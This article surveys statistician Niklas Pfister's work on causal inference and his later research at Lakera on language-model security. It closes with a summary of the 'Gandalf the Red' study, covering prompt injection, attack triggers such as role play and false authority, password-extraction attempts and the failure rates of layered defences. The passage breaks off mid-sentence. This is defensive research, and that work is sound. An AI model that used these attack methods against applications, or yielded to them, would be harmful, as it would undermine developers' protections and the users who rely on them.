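# Niklas Pfister: from causal statistics to the security of language models

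## Doctoral work at ETH Zurich: finding causes through stability

Niklas Pfister is a statistician who works on causal inference, which means estimating from data what would happen if part of a system changed, and on the security of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. He took his doctorate at ETH Zurich in 2019, joined the University of Copenhagen as a tenure-track assistant professor in January 2020 and became an associate professor on 1 August 2023. These dates come from two University of Copenhagen staff notices, *Niklas Pfister, assistant professor* (2020) and the later *Niklas Andreas Pfister, Associate Professor*. According to his web page, he then moved to Lakera AI, an AI security company in Zurich, where he is now a senior research scientist. He still publishes on causal inference. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (Vollmer, Pfister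 and Weichwald, 2026), which gives his affiliation as Lakera, shows how to estimate a causal effect when an unobserved factor influences both the treatment and the outcome.

### Causes and stable relations

An ordinary statistical model fitted to records of barometer readings and weather will forecast rain well as long as nobody moves the barometer's needle by hand, which would change the reading but not the weather. Moving the needle is an intervention, a change made to part of a system by an experimenter or by circumstances. To predict the effect of an intervention, a model has to contain the causes of the outcome, and a single passively collected dataset is usually not enough to distinguish those causes from variables that are only correlated with the outcome.

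But researchers often have more than that, such as data from before and after a reform, from animals on two diets, or from several runs of a laboratory experiment. Each set of conditions is called an environment. Some relations between variables change from one environment to the next, and those that stay the same are called invariant, or stable. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, illustrate the difference with a program that tells cows from camels in photographs. Cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, so the background colour is a useful clue. But if 95% of the animals in one collection of photographs stand on their usual ground and only 70% in another, background colour is a less reliable clue in the second collection, while body shape works equally well in both.

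Economists and statisticians have known since at least the 1940s that causal relations have this stability. If someone intervenes on one mechanism in a system, the others stay the same. So, given all its direct causes, a variable Y should behave the same way in every environment, provided nobody has intervened on Y itself. Pfister's thesis, "Intervention stability in statistics: Benefiting from causality", is named after this property. His supervisors were Peter Bühlmann and Jonas Peters, who shortly before had found a way to reason in the other direction, inferring causes from whatever is stable.

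### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) called the method invariant causal prediction in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. The paper was presented to the Royal Statistical Society on 11 May 2016, and the society's journal published it that year as *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*.

The procedure starts with a target Y, a list of candidate predictors, and data from at least two environments. For every set of predictors, including the empty set, a statistical test checks whether Y depends on that set in the same way in all environments. In the linear case, this means the same regression coefficients and the same noise distribution. The procedure reports only the variables that belong to every set that passes.

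The guarantee has a short proof. Call the set of direct causes S\*. It is invariant, so a test with error level α wrongly rejects it with probability at most α. If the test does not reject S\*, then S\* is one of the sets being intersected, so the intersection can contain only direct causes. The reported set therefore lies within the true causes with probability at least 1 − α. With twenty candidates there are over a million sets to test, but the method requires no correction for the number of sets because the guarantee depends only on the test of S\* being correct.

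A small example, made up for illustration, shows the steps at work. Let Y = 2X + noise, where the noise has variance 1, and let Z = Y + separate noise. X is a cause of Y, and Z is an effect of it. In the first environment X has variance 1 and the noise in Z has variance 1. In the second, X has variance 4 and the noise in Z has variance 17. With unlimited data, the four possible sets of predictors give these results:

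| Predictors of Y | First environment | Second environment | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | variance of Y is 5 | variance of Y is 17 | no |
| {X} | slope 2, leftover variance 1 | slope 2, leftover variance 1 | yes |
| {Z} | slope 0.83 | slope 0.50 | no |
| {X, Z} | slopes 1.00 and 0.50 | slopes 1.89 and 0.06 | no |

Only {X} passes, and the method returns X. Z predicts Y quite well in the first environment, so a purely predictive method would use it.

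A small change to the example shows why the intersection is necessary. If the noise in Z has variance 1 in both environments, regressing Y on X and Z gives slopes of 1 and 0.5 in both, so {X, Z} passes as well as {X}. The intersection of the two sets is {X}, so the answer is still X. If instead X has variance 1 in both environments and only the noise in Z changes, Y has variance 5 in both, so the empty set passes and the intersection is empty. X still causes Y, but the method cannot detect this because the distribution of X doesn't change between environments.

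On real data, the test has to allow for chance differences between environments. Peters and colleagues propose two versions. The faster one fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its residuals (the differences between actual and predicted values) across environments. They illustrate the method with gene-knockout experiments. The activity of the gene YMR321C clearly varies more in the experiments with interventions than in those without, so the test rejects the empty set of predictors. When they account for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant. The analyst does not need to know which genes the interventions act on directly, as long as the target is not one of them.

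The main assumption is that no intervention acts directly on Y. Such an intervention breaks the stability of Y's own mechanism, so every set will probably fail and the method will return nothing. It also returns nothing when there is only one environment, or when the environments differ too little. An empty answer is never false, since the empty set lies within any set of causes, but it gives the user very little information. According to Gu and colleagues, the method also usually returns an empty answer when there are too few interventions. They also prove that, with two environments and linear relations, deciding whether any non-trivial invariant set exists is NP-hard, which means that no fast general algorithm is known and most computer scientists expect none.

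Work on both difficulties continues. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) replaces the enumeration of all sets with an optimisation that can discard many of them at once. In the paper's experiments, this method detects more true causes than the 2016 method at the same error rate. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) shows that when the environments are rich enough, the sets that pass are exactly those that contain all direct causes of Y and none of its direct or indirect effects. The direct causes are then the smallest invariant set, so the intersection recovers them.

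### Data without known environments

Invariant causal prediction requires someone to specify which environment each observation belongs to. Nobody can do this for an economic time series, because conditions change, perhaps gradually, at dates no one has recorded. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters, 2018) removes this requirement when the data have a natural order, such as order in time.

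Pfister and his co-authors explain that estimating the dates of the changes first, then applying the existing method to the segments, can miss changes. To keep the guarantee, an analyst must look for changes only in Y, and a change in the predictors may not be visible there. Their own procedure fits one regression of Y on a candidate set over the whole period, without estimating the dates. It then rescales the residuals and compares them between many pairs of time blocks drawn from a grid. If the set is invariant and the noise is Gaussian, the distribution of the rescaled residuals does not depend on the unknown coefficients or the noise variance. The analyst can therefore simulate that distribution to find how large a difference between blocks chance alone would produce, taking all the overlapping comparisons into account.

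It matters which quantities a stability test compares. Take 200 observations in which the slope of Y on X is 1 for the first hundred and −1 for the second. The pooled slope is about zero, and a plot of the residuals against time looks the same throughout, although the relation has reversed. Only a test that regresses the residuals on X within each block will detect the change. The faster test in the original method has the same weakness, which Zhang and colleagues give as one reason their test has higher power. Pfister and his co-authors found a similar problem with the Chow test, a standard check for equality of two regressions. It tests the coefficients and noise variance together, and so needs more data than necessary to detect a change in the coefficients. Testing the two separately and combining the results detects much smaller changes with the same amount of data.

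Adding past values of all variables to the regression extends the method to time series, where it can find effects that occur within a single time step. Granger causality, the usual tool in economics, generally misses these because it relies on causes coming before their effects.

Their application concerns the Swiss National Bank. The target is the monthly change in the exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc from January 1999 to January 2017. Six of the nine candidate causes describe the bank's policy, such as the call money rate and the make-up of its balance sheet, and three describe the economy (Swiss GDP, euro-zone GDP and Swiss inflation). Two candidates stood out: the share of foreign currency investments in the bank's assets and Swiss GDP. With four months of past values in the model, three of the five tests found both significant at the 5% level, while the other two lacked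 the statistical power to do so.

The first finding is plausible, since buying foreign currency is a known way for the bank to hold the franc down. The second is more doubtful than the paper suggests. Pfister and colleagues interpolated quarterly GDP to months and converted it to euros at the monthly average exchange rate, so this predictor already contains a version of the target. They also chose tests sensitive to changes in variance after seeing that only the variance was unstable. They present the example as an illustration, which seems right.

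Like the method it extends, the sequential method doesn't allow direct interventions on Y, and it returns an empty, uninformative answer if the predictors never change. Because of the first limit, an analyst can't map the whole system by treating each variable in turn as the target. Learning the causes of one variable requires interventions on the others, which then can't serve as targets unless the analyst knows where the interventions occurred and can drop the affected data.

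One of the optional tests in the sequential paper checks whether the residuals are independent of time, using software from an earlier project. In *Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence* (2016), Pfister, Bühlmann, Bernhard Schölkopf and Peters developed tests of whether several variables are all independent of one another. Checking each pair is not enough. When two fair coins are tossed, the result of the first, the result of the second and whether they match are independent in pairs, yet any two of them determine the third. They represent the variables' actual joint distribution, and the distribution the variables would have if they were independent, as two points in a space of functions. The squared distance between the points, which they call dHSIC, is zero exactly when the variables are jointly independent, given a suitable choice of space. They built three tests on this distance,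 one using permutations, one a bootstrap and one a quick approximation. Many causal models assume jointly independent noise terms, so a test of this kind can show that a model is wrong.

### Prediction in new experiments

The intersection of all stable sets is a cautious list of causes, but it can predict poorly because it may leave out variables that matter. In the last year of his doctorate, Pfister turned to methods that require both stability and predictive accuracy.

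The first, CausalKinetiX, is for systems that chemists and biologists describe with differential equations, in which the rate of change of one substance depends on the amounts of others. Pfister, Bauer and Peters (2019), in *Learning stable and predictive structures in kinetic systems*, assume that the equation for one target substance is the same in every experiment, while everything else may change arbitrarily. They do not model the rest of the system, so the method needs much less computation and mistakes about the other substances do not affect the result.

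Each candidate equation receives a non-invariance score, which comes from drawing two curves through the same measurements of the target:

1. The first curve is a smooth line through the data from one experimental run. It makes no use of the candidate equation and serves as a baseline.
2. The candidate equation is then fitted to all the other experiments, leaving out the one that the run belongs to. With the measured predictors from the run, it yields a predicted rate of change at each time point.
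3. The second curve is again a smooth line through the data of the run, but its slope must equal the predicted rate at every time point.
4. The score is the increase in squared error from the first curve to the second, divided by the squared error of the first, and averaged over all runs.

The score T is the average of (RSS_B − RSS_A) / RSS_A, where RSS is the residual sum of squares and A and B are the two curves. A score of 0.2 would mean that making the curve obey the equation raises the RSS by 20% on average. An equation scores badly if it describes the target poorly, or if it fits each experiment well but only with different coefficients, because coefficients from the other experiments then give the wrong slopes. The method can also rank individual variables by the share of the best-scoring equations that include them. In more than half of 500 simulations of a known sugar and protein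 reaction, this ranking put all the true causes ahead of every false one.

The main test on real data used a metabolic network. Biologists had measured one target and 411 metabolites at 11 time points under five experimental conditions, with three biological replicates of each. There were too many possible equations to try them all, so Pfister and his coauthors first cut the list to 100 possible terms and then searched all equations with three. The rival method chose its equation only by how closely it fitted the data.

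| Average squared error | Data already seen | Held-out experiments |
|---|---|---|
| CausalKinetiX | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| Predictive rival, 10 terms | 0.83 | 2.95 |
| Predictive rival, 3 terms | – | 3.45 |

The competing model with ten terms fit the training data better than the model chosen for stability, but did about twice as badly on experiments left out of the fitting. The search for stability is a more likely explanation for this difference than model size. Larger models overfit more easily, but the competing model with only three terms did even worse.

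The comparison is less strict than "held-out" suggests. Pfister and colleagues chose the form of each equation using all five experiments and left one out only when estimating the coefficients, so the omitted experiment had already influenced which terms were in the equation. The rival method had the same advantage, and the supplement contains a stricter comparison. Five conditions in one network are still limited evidence. Good prediction also does not show that the three terms are the real causes, and Pfister and colleagues offer the ranking as a source of candidates for further experiments. In *Uncovering in vivo biochemical patterns from time-series metabolic dynamics* (2022), other researchers used CausalKinetiX in a similar way, to supply the links of a metabolic network, which they then searched for groups of compounds that work together.

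Stabilized regression applies the same trade-off to ordinary regression. Pfister developed it with the biologists Evan Williams and Ruedi Aebersold and with his two supervisors, and first posted it in November 2019. A regression on every available predictor may fail in a new environment, while a regression on the direct causes alone holds up but is less precise than it could be. The method, described in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, fits a separate regression for each set of predictors and averages the results, giving most of the weight to sets that are both stable and accurate. In the variant of the earlier example where the noise in Z never changes, Z is not a cause of Y and invariant causal prediction leaves it out, but adding it to X halves the leftover variance in both environments. Pfister and his colleagues call the best such set the stable blanket and prove that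 no other set that carries over to new environments predicts more accurately. They applied the method to protein levels in the livers of mice on low-fat and high-fat diets, searching 3,939 genes for those related to one gene known to take part in making cholesterol. Many of the genes it selected belong to the cholesterol pathway or a neighbouring one. The analysis also separates genes whose relation to the target gene is the same on both diets from those whose relation depends on the diet.

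## Copenhagen, from 2020: causal methods for biology and decisions

In January 2020, Pfister joined the statistics and probability section of the University of Copenhagen's mathematics department and the Copenhagen Causality Lab, where his former supervisor Jonas Peters also worked. In 2021 he won a Novo Nordisk Emerging Investigator grant, which, according to the university, let him build his own group to develop statistical methods for microbiome data. By his promotion in August 2023, he also belonged to ELLIS (a European network of AI researchers), the Pioneer Center for AI and the Copenhagen Gut Microbiome Hub.

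*Causal inference for complex data structures* (Pfister, 2021), a two-page research statement from December of that year, explains what Pfister wanted to do in Copenhagen. He distinguishes observational tasks, such as estimating how many people in a population smoke, from causal tasks, such as estimating how many would smoke after a ban on tobacco advertising. Observational tasks need only interpolation, he writes, while causal tasks need extrapolation from the observed system to the changed one. The conclusions then depend heavily on the assumptions behind that extrapolation, so it is "crucial to understand the limitations of these assumptions".

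He planned to use knowledge of how data arise to rule out as many models as possible. The statement gives two examples of data with useful structure: microbiome measurements and records of past decisions, such as a doctor's choice of treatments.

### Microbiome data

The microbiome consists of the microorganisms that live in or on a body, and researchers have linked it to obesity, mental illness and many other conditions. Sequencing a sample gives each microbe's share of the total, but not the number of each. Suppose a sample contains three microbes and the first one doubles:

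| | Microbe 1 | Microbe 2 | Microbe 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count before | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Share before | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Count after | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Share after | 18% | 27% | 55% |

The second microbe's share falls from 30% to 27% although its count stays the same. If the first microbe causes a disease, patients tend to have smaller shares of the other two, and a naive analysis could make those two appear to protect against it.

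Shares also make a fitted model hard to interpret. Because they sum to one, a model that predicts an outcome from the first share, x₁, makes the same predictions as one that uses 1 − x₂ − x₃. A standard measure of a variable's influence is the change in the prediction when that variable increases and the others stay fixed. It gives the first microbe an influence of 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. No real sample could have one share increase while the others stay fixed, because its shares would no longer sum to one.

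In *Supervised learning and model analysis with compositional data*, Huang, Ailer and colleagues (2023) avoid this impossible change by multiplying one microbe's share by a factor c and then rescaling all the shares to sum to one. The table shows this for c = 2. A microbe's compositional feature influence is the rate at which the prediction changes as c increases from 1, averaged over samples. Both versions of the model above give the first microbe the same influence. For a single sample it is x₁(1 − x₁), or 0.09 for the sample in the table before the change. For a second measure, they fix one share at a chosen value, rescale the others to fit, and plot the average prediction against that value.

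The paper, on which Pfister is the last author, also introduces KernelBiome, a prediction method. The traditional alternative is the log-contrast model, which uses the logarithms of the shares with coefficients that sum to zero, so that only ratios between microbes matter. In the table, the ratio of the second microbe to the third is 1 to 2 both before and after. But many microbes are absent from most samples, and zero has no logarithm, so analysts usually add a small constant to the data. Their results then depend on the constant they choose. The log-contrast model also can't represent interactions between microbes.

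KernelBiome uses a function called a kernel to score how similar a new sample is to each training sample, and its prediction is a weighted sum of these scores. By default, the software tries 55 kernels and keeps the one that predicts best on held-out data. Some kernels accept zeros directly. Another reproduces the log-contrast model but treats the added constant as a setting to tune, so KernelBiome can use this simpler model when nothing more complex predicts better. In a log-contrast model, the feature influences equal the coefficients.

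Huang and colleagues tested KernelBiome on 33 public microbiome datasets against a random forest, a support vector machine, and penalised linear and log-contrast regression. It was the best or close to the best on all of them. On 30 datasets it did significantly better than a trivial guess, such as always predicting the most common class. On two of the other three, no method did. Users can also tell the software which microbes are related. In a test with artificial outcomes, this improved the predictions when related microbes had similar effects and made them worse when their effects differed.

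These results concern prediction. In data from 130 people, some healthy and some with liver cirrhosis, the gut bacterium *Prevotella timonensis* had a feature influence of 0.07, which means the model's predicted response rises on average when only this microbe becomes more abundant. This does not show whether more of a certain microbe affects a person's health, which is the causal question in Pfister's research statement. Cirrhosis may change the gut bacteria, or a third factor may affect both. Huang and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration and draw no biological conclusions from it.

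### Decision rules for new environments

A rule for choosing treatments can work well in the hospitals whose records it came from and fail in another. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) applies invariance to this problem. Each record contains a patient's features, the action taken, the resulting reward (a measure of how well things went) and the environment, such as the hospital. A policy is a rule that chooses an action from the features. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst environment, even if that environment is not in the data. Peters and Pfister are the senior authors, and Thams was a doctoral student of Peters at the lab.

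The difficulty comes from unrecorded causes of the reward. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a patient gets a benefit of U from one drug and −U from another, where U is a hidden genetic factor. In the training hospitals, a blood test equals U plus noise, so the best policy is to give the first drug when the test is positive and the second otherwise. If U and the noise are independent and both standard normal, this policy gains 0.56 per patient on average. In a new hospital where the test equals −U plus noise, the same policy loses 0.56 per patient on average.

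If the hospitals had recorded U, they would not need a special method. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that when nothing relevant is unobserved, an analyst can simply pool the data and ignore the environments. Otherwise, their approach relies on three main assumptions:

- Environments may change the features and the hidden factors, but not the way in which these and the action together produce the reward.
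- At least one set of observed features is invariant. If a policy uses only these features, the reward depends on them in the same way in every environment.
- Any set that is invariant in the observed environments is also invariant in new ones. Data from the observed environments cannot confirm this.

The procedure goes through the possible sets of features:

1. For each set, it resamples the past records so that they resemble data from a policy that uses only those features. A record's weight is the probability of its action under the new policy divided by the probability under the old one.
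2. It predicts the reward from the chosen features and tests whether the prediction errors have the same mean in all environments.
3. If the set passes, it finds the best policy that uses only those features and estimates its reward.
4. After trying all the sets, it returns the policy with the highest estimated reward, or nothing if no set has passed.

The resampling is necessary because the doctors in the records may have based their decisions on an unstable feature. Their choices would then differ between environments for reasons unrelated to the set being tested, and an invariant set could fail the test. To compute the weights, the analyst has to know or estimate how the doctors chose, and every action must have had some chance of being chosen.

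Because the goal is a good decision, the procedure can pick the most useful of the sets that pass, whereas invariant causal prediction intersects them. In theory, the best invariant policy does at least as well in every environment as always taking the same action. Under further assumptions, it is also the best of all policies in the worst case. The most important assumption is that the possible environments include some in which the unstable features carry no information about the hidden factors.

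The main experiment uses records of about 5,700 patients on warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely between people. The records include each patient's optimal dose, so Saengkyongam and colleagues could score any policy that recommends a low, medium or high dose. They grouped the 21 research centres into four environments that roughly match continents, trained on three and tested on the fourth. On the original data, the invariant policy performed about as well as policies that ignored the environments.

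They then removed two genetic factors from the data and added an artificial feature whose relation to those factors differed between environments. The invariant policy now beat both alternatives in most test environments and came close to a policy designed to ignore the artificial feature. In one environment, the method failed to exclude the feature, possibly because the three training environments did not differ enough for the test to detect the instability. The experiment shows that the method can protect against a known kind of instability, but not that real warfarin data contain it.

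Pfister also helped organise a competition on learning to control systems from past data, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Weichwald, Mogensen and colleagues (2022) describe its two tasks in *Learning by Doing*. Participants had to bring simulated chemical reactions to a target concentration and guide simulated robot arms along a path. In both tasks, the winner inferred a model of the system and used it to choose the controls. On the chemical task, where lower scores are better, the winner scored 0.089, close to the 0.087 of a solution that used the true equations. A neural network that predicted the target directly came second with 0.34. However, participants already knew the general form of the chemical equations, which gave an advantage to anyone who built a model.

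### Conclusions outside the range of the data

To keep the problem manageable, Saengkyongam and colleagues assume that the same feature values can occur in every environment. A new hospital may have more elderly patients than the others, but not patients older than any in the data. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, deal with the case this assumption excludes. Pfister did part of the work during a research stay at ETH Zurich, and the June 2024 version lists Copenhagen as his only affiliation.

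They use "extrapolation" more narrowly than the 2021 statement does, to mean drawing conclusions about an average or a quantile of the outcome at predictor values outside those that can occur in the data, whether or not anyone has intervened. A straight-line model extrapolates easily, but only because it assumes that the line continues. Flexible methods also make such assumptions, but implicitly. For example, a random forest's predictions stay constant beyond the data, while a neural network's tend to follow a straight line, so two methods that agree within the data can disagree widely outside it.

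Pfister and Bühlmann assume instead that the function is no more extreme outside the data than inside. In the simplest version, its slope in any direction stays between the smallest and largest slopes in that direction within the data. With one predictor, if the slopes lie between m and M and the data end at x₀, then for any larger x:

f(x₀) + m(x − x₀) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + M(x − x₀)

As an invented example, suppose the data cover trees with crowns of up to 100 square metres, and trees with crowns of that size have 300 kg of foliage on average. If each extra square metre adds between 2 and 5 kg within the data, a crown of 110 square metres should have between 320 and 350 kg, and one of 150 between 400 and 550 kg. The range widens with distance from the data, so predictions become less certain. If the slope is the same throughout the data, the two bounds coincide. A variant of the method limits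 the curvature rather than the slope.

Inside the data the bounds also coincide, so with enough observations the method changes nothing there. Outside the data, the midpoint between the bounds is the prediction with the smallest worst-case error. Dividing the distance between the bounds by the typical size of the noise gives a score for how risky a prediction is. A score above 1 means that the uncertainty from extrapolation exceeds the noise. In simulations where half the test points lay outside the data, the error stayed low for about 75% of points when Pfister and Bühlmann ranked them by this score, compared with 50% when they ranked them by distance to the nearest observation.

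The software takes any existing model's predictions at the observed points, estimates the slopes from them and computes the bounds. Pfister and Bühlmann tested it on two real tasks, predicting the foliage mass of trees from crown area and the age of abalone (a shellfish) from measurements such as length and weight. They aimed for intervals that contain the true value 80% of the time. When they left out random eighths of the data, standard intervals from forests and neural networks came close to 80%. When they sorted the data by crown area or shell length and left out one size range at a time, the standard intervals contained the true value too rarely in some ranges. The adjusted intervals avoided this but were often wider than necessary.

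Pfister and Bühlmann take this as evidence that their assumption holds in both datasets, but acknowledge that nobody can check it where there are no data. The test is also easier than it may seem, because all but the smallest and largest of the eight size ranges have observations on both sides.

The method cannot extrapolate to new categories, such as a species missing from the data, and it does not show that a correlation is causal. An analyst who already has grounds for a causal interpretation can use it to bound the effect of a dose that no patient has received. The paper also mentions applying the results of an adult drug trial to infants. The simplest version of the method would then require the drug's effect to change no faster with age in infancy than among adults, which a doctor would have good reason to doubt.

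## The move to Lakera and the Gandalf study

Pfister's affiliation changed from the University of Copenhagen to Lakera around the end of 2024. *Instrumental Variable Estimation of Distributional Causal Effects* (Kook and Pfister, 2024), from June, and *Sparse Causal Effect Estimation using Two-Sample Summary Statistics* (Huang, Pfister and Bowden, 2024), dated 18 October, list only Copenhagen as his affiliation. The announcement of a talk in Munich on 9 September, about the extrapolation method of Pfister and Bühlmann, also listed Copenhagen. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in January 2025, lists his affiliation as Lakera.

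The affiliations on Pfister's papers show only roughly when he moved, since authors often list the institution where they did the work. The June 2025 version of *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) still lists only Copenhagen for him. The two posts may have overlapped. An undated Lakera team page describes him as both a researcher at the company and a professor in Copenhagen, while his own page describes the professorship as a past position. Lakera is his only affiliation on two papers from early 2026, *Many Experiments, Few Repetitions, Unpaired Data, and Sparse Effects* (Schur, Pfister and colleagues, 2026) and *Invariance-based dynamic regret minimization* (Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister, 2026).

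David Haber, Mateo Rojas-Carulla and Matthias Kraft founded Lakera in 2021, according to Check Point (2025), the security company that later bought it. Lakera has offices in Zurich and San Francisco and sells software that tests AI applications for weaknesses and protects them while they run. Rojas-Carulla, its head of research, has a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge and the Max Planck Institute. Pfister writes on his web page that he develops methods to keep generative AI applications safe and secure, and that understanding the inner workings of large models is "a crucial step in developing effective defenses".

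*Gandalf the Red* has 26 authors, including Lakera's three founders. Pfister, Václav Volhejn and Manuel Knott contributed equally. The team presented the paper in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Lakera has a commercial interest in the subject, but the team released its data and code, so outsiders can check the analysis.

### Prompt attacks and defences

An LLM application is a program built around a language model, such as a customer-support chatbot or a tool that answers questions from a company's documents. The developer usually writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message. The model has no strict way to separate these instructions from the other text it receives. A prompt attack exploits this weakness with text meant to divert the model from its task. Pfister and colleagues compare prompt attacks to SQL injection,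 an older attack in which someone hides database commands in input that should be plain data, such as a web form entry.

In a direct attack, the attacker types the text into the application. In an indirect attack, the attacker puts it in a document or on a website that the application will read. An attack typically combines a payload, the action the attacker wants the model to take, with a trigger, a technique that makes the model more likely to take it. Triggers include role play, disguised spelling and appeals to a false authority.

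Developers can add a filter that blocks suspicious inputs or outputs. They can also change the model's behaviour through the system prompt or further training, or rewrite incoming text to remove anything malicious. None of these defences is perfect, and all of them can interfere with legitimate requests.

The usual tests can make a defence look better than it is. Many use a fixed set of known attacks, some of which model providers already block. Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to break an application, produces attacks adapted to the defence. But human red-teaming is expensive, and automated versions tend to produce similar attacks. It is also often hard to tell whether an attack succeeded, so many evaluations check only whether a defence recognises malicious intent.

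### Scoring a defence

The team's framework, the Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model (D-SEC), models attackers and legitimate users as two separate populations. It analyses whole sessions, where a session is the sequence of messages that one person sends to an application. An attacker can adjust each attempt after seeing the previous reply, and testing messages in isolation doesn't capture this. For example, if a defence stopped 95% of attacks and attempts were independent, someone who tried twenty times would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

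D-SEC leaves the choice of measures to the developer, but Pfister and colleagues propose two for general use:

- The attacker failure rate (AFR) is the share of attacker sessions in which no attack succeeds.
- The session completion rate (SCR) is the share of user sessions in which the defence never blocks a message.

They combine security Q and user utility R into one number, the developer utility:

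V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how much the developer cares about undisturbed users relative to security. As an invented example, take two defences, with AFR as Q and SCR as R:

| | AFR | SCR | V at λ = 0.2 | V at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Defence B | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.825 |

The stricter defence A is better when λ is below about 0.44, and B is better when it is above. A developer still has to choose λ, but the formula makes that choice explicit. As defined here, the measures count all successful attacks equally, although a developer could weight them by severity.

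### The game and the experiment

Gandalf is an online game that Lakera has run since May 2023. A language model's system prompt contains a secret password, and the player tries to get the model to reveal it. The player must enter the password in a separate field to reach the next level, so the game automatically records whether an attack worked. By the time of the paper, more than a million players had submitted over 40 million prompts and guesses.

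This makes success easy to recognise, but only for one kind of attack. There is no such clear evidence when an attacker gets an application to misuse a tool or give a biased answer. Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that conclusions about applications in general need data from other tasks.

For the study, they ran a modified version of the game from 1 October to 7 November 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions from 15,448 players. Each player received one of three OpenAI models at random, and one of three settings: an open-ended chatbot, a tool that summarises text, or a chatbot that may only talk about wizards. Everyone started with levels A and B, then played the three C levels in random order before reaching D. The table gives the share of attackers who failed at each level of the open-ended chatbot.

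| Level and defence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: none | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| B: short instruction to keep the password secret | 21% | 38% | 20% |
| C1: B plus a filter for certain words | 52% | 66% | 43% |
| C2: B plus a second call to the model, to check the exchange | 15% | 56% | 39% |
| C3: long, detailed system prompt | 82% | 88% | 93% |
| D: C1, C2 and C3 combined | 81% | 100% | 78% |

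Random assignment makes the groups of players comparable at the start, but not at the later levels, because players advance only by winning. This explains some odd results. With GPT-3.5, fewer attackers failed against C2 than against B, although C2 includes B. In six of the nine combinations of model and setting, fewer attackers failed against D than against C3, even though D includes C3's strong prompt. Players who reached D had already beaten each of its components separately, so they were probably more skilled or persistent than the average player.

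The table also does not reliably show which type of defence is best. Pfister and colleagues put more work into the strong prompt than into the C2 checker, so they warn against general rankings. The checker used the same model as the application, so one attack could often fool both. For the first three weeks, the strong prompt of the open-ended chatbot mistakenly contained a second, incorrect password. The team believes this had little effect but did not investigate it.

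All the models date from 2024, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models. The team later resubmitted recorded prompts to GPT-4o, also from 2024. The team's software counted GPT-4o's replies as "unblocked" more often than those of the other models, but in many of them GPT-4o withheld the password without using any of the standard refusal phrases the software searched for. Resubmitting recorded prompts also can't reproduce how players would have adapted to the new model.

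### Costs for legitimate users

Everyone who plays Gandalf is an attacker, so the team needed other data to measure how the defences affect legitimate users. It took 1,000 ordinary prompts from a public chat dataset and wrote 60 borderline ones, such as questions about ciphers or password safety, which are harmless but resemble attacks. It sent both sets to every combination of model and defence for the open-ended chatbot.

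With GPT-4o-mini, the combined defence wrongly blocked 2.2% of the ordinary prompts but 32.2% of the borderline ones. There are so few borderline prompts that the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 21% to 46%. Neither set represents the users of an actual product, so a developer would need to collect messages from their own application, as Pfister and colleagues recommend.

A system prompt written for security can also change the answers ordinary users receive even when it blocks nothing, so a count of blocked messages doesn't measure its full effect. With GPT-4, the strong system prompt caused refusals on 0.2% of ordinary prompts, but answers were typically about 15% shorter than those of the undefended model. The short instruction of level B reduced their length by about 2%. The content of the answers also changed, according to a standard measure of text similarity.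 Pfister and colleagues take these changes as a sign of lower quality. That is plausible, but nobody rated the answers, and a shorter answer can be just as useful.

### Three ways to improve the trade-off

The first strategy is to give the application a narrower task. Players solved fewer levels on average in the two restricted settings, whichever model they faced:

| Average levels solved | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
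|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chatbot | 1.95 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| Wizard chatbot | 1.81 | 1.12 | 1.37 |
| Summarisation | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

The game assigned settings at random, so differences between players are unlikely to explain the result. However, besides the breadth of the task, the settings also differed in their instructions and examples, and the wizard chatbot's word filter blocked every message that did not contain the word "wizard".

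The advantage also disappears at level D. Pfister and colleagues report that 2.9% of players beat it in the open-ended setting, compared with 6.3% for summarisation and 6.4% for the wizard chatbot. These percentages match the number of players who solved D divided by the number who solved all the C levels, so they probably include people who stopped before trying D, which would explain why they are lower than the success rates implied by the earlier table. The restricted settings had eliminated more players by then, which may have left a stronger group. Of everyone who started, 0.7% solved D with the open-ended chatbot, 0.4% with summarisation and 1.0% with the wizard chatbot. The study therefore supports narrowing the task as a way to stop typical attackers, but not the most capable ones. It doesn't show how much the restriction reduces usefulness, since the team tested legitimate prompts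 only on the open-ended chatbot.

The second strategy is to combine defences. To compare them on the same attacks, the team took the last prompt of each C-level session in the two chatbot settings, removed duplicates and sent the rest to all three C-level defences. It excluded prompts that the short instruction of level B already blocked. Only 14.5% of the remaining attacks failed against all three defences, while 87% failed against at least one. The defences catch different attacks, so a combination stops more than any one alone.

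Blocking every message that any defence flags has a price, since only 62% of the borderline prompts then get through. If all three defences must agree, 99% get through, but so do most attacks. Between these extremes lie other rules, such as requiring two particular defences to agree. Three defences that each either block or allow a message produce eight possible patterns, and a rule can block or allow each pattern, which gives 256 rules. The team searched them all for the one with the highest developer utility:

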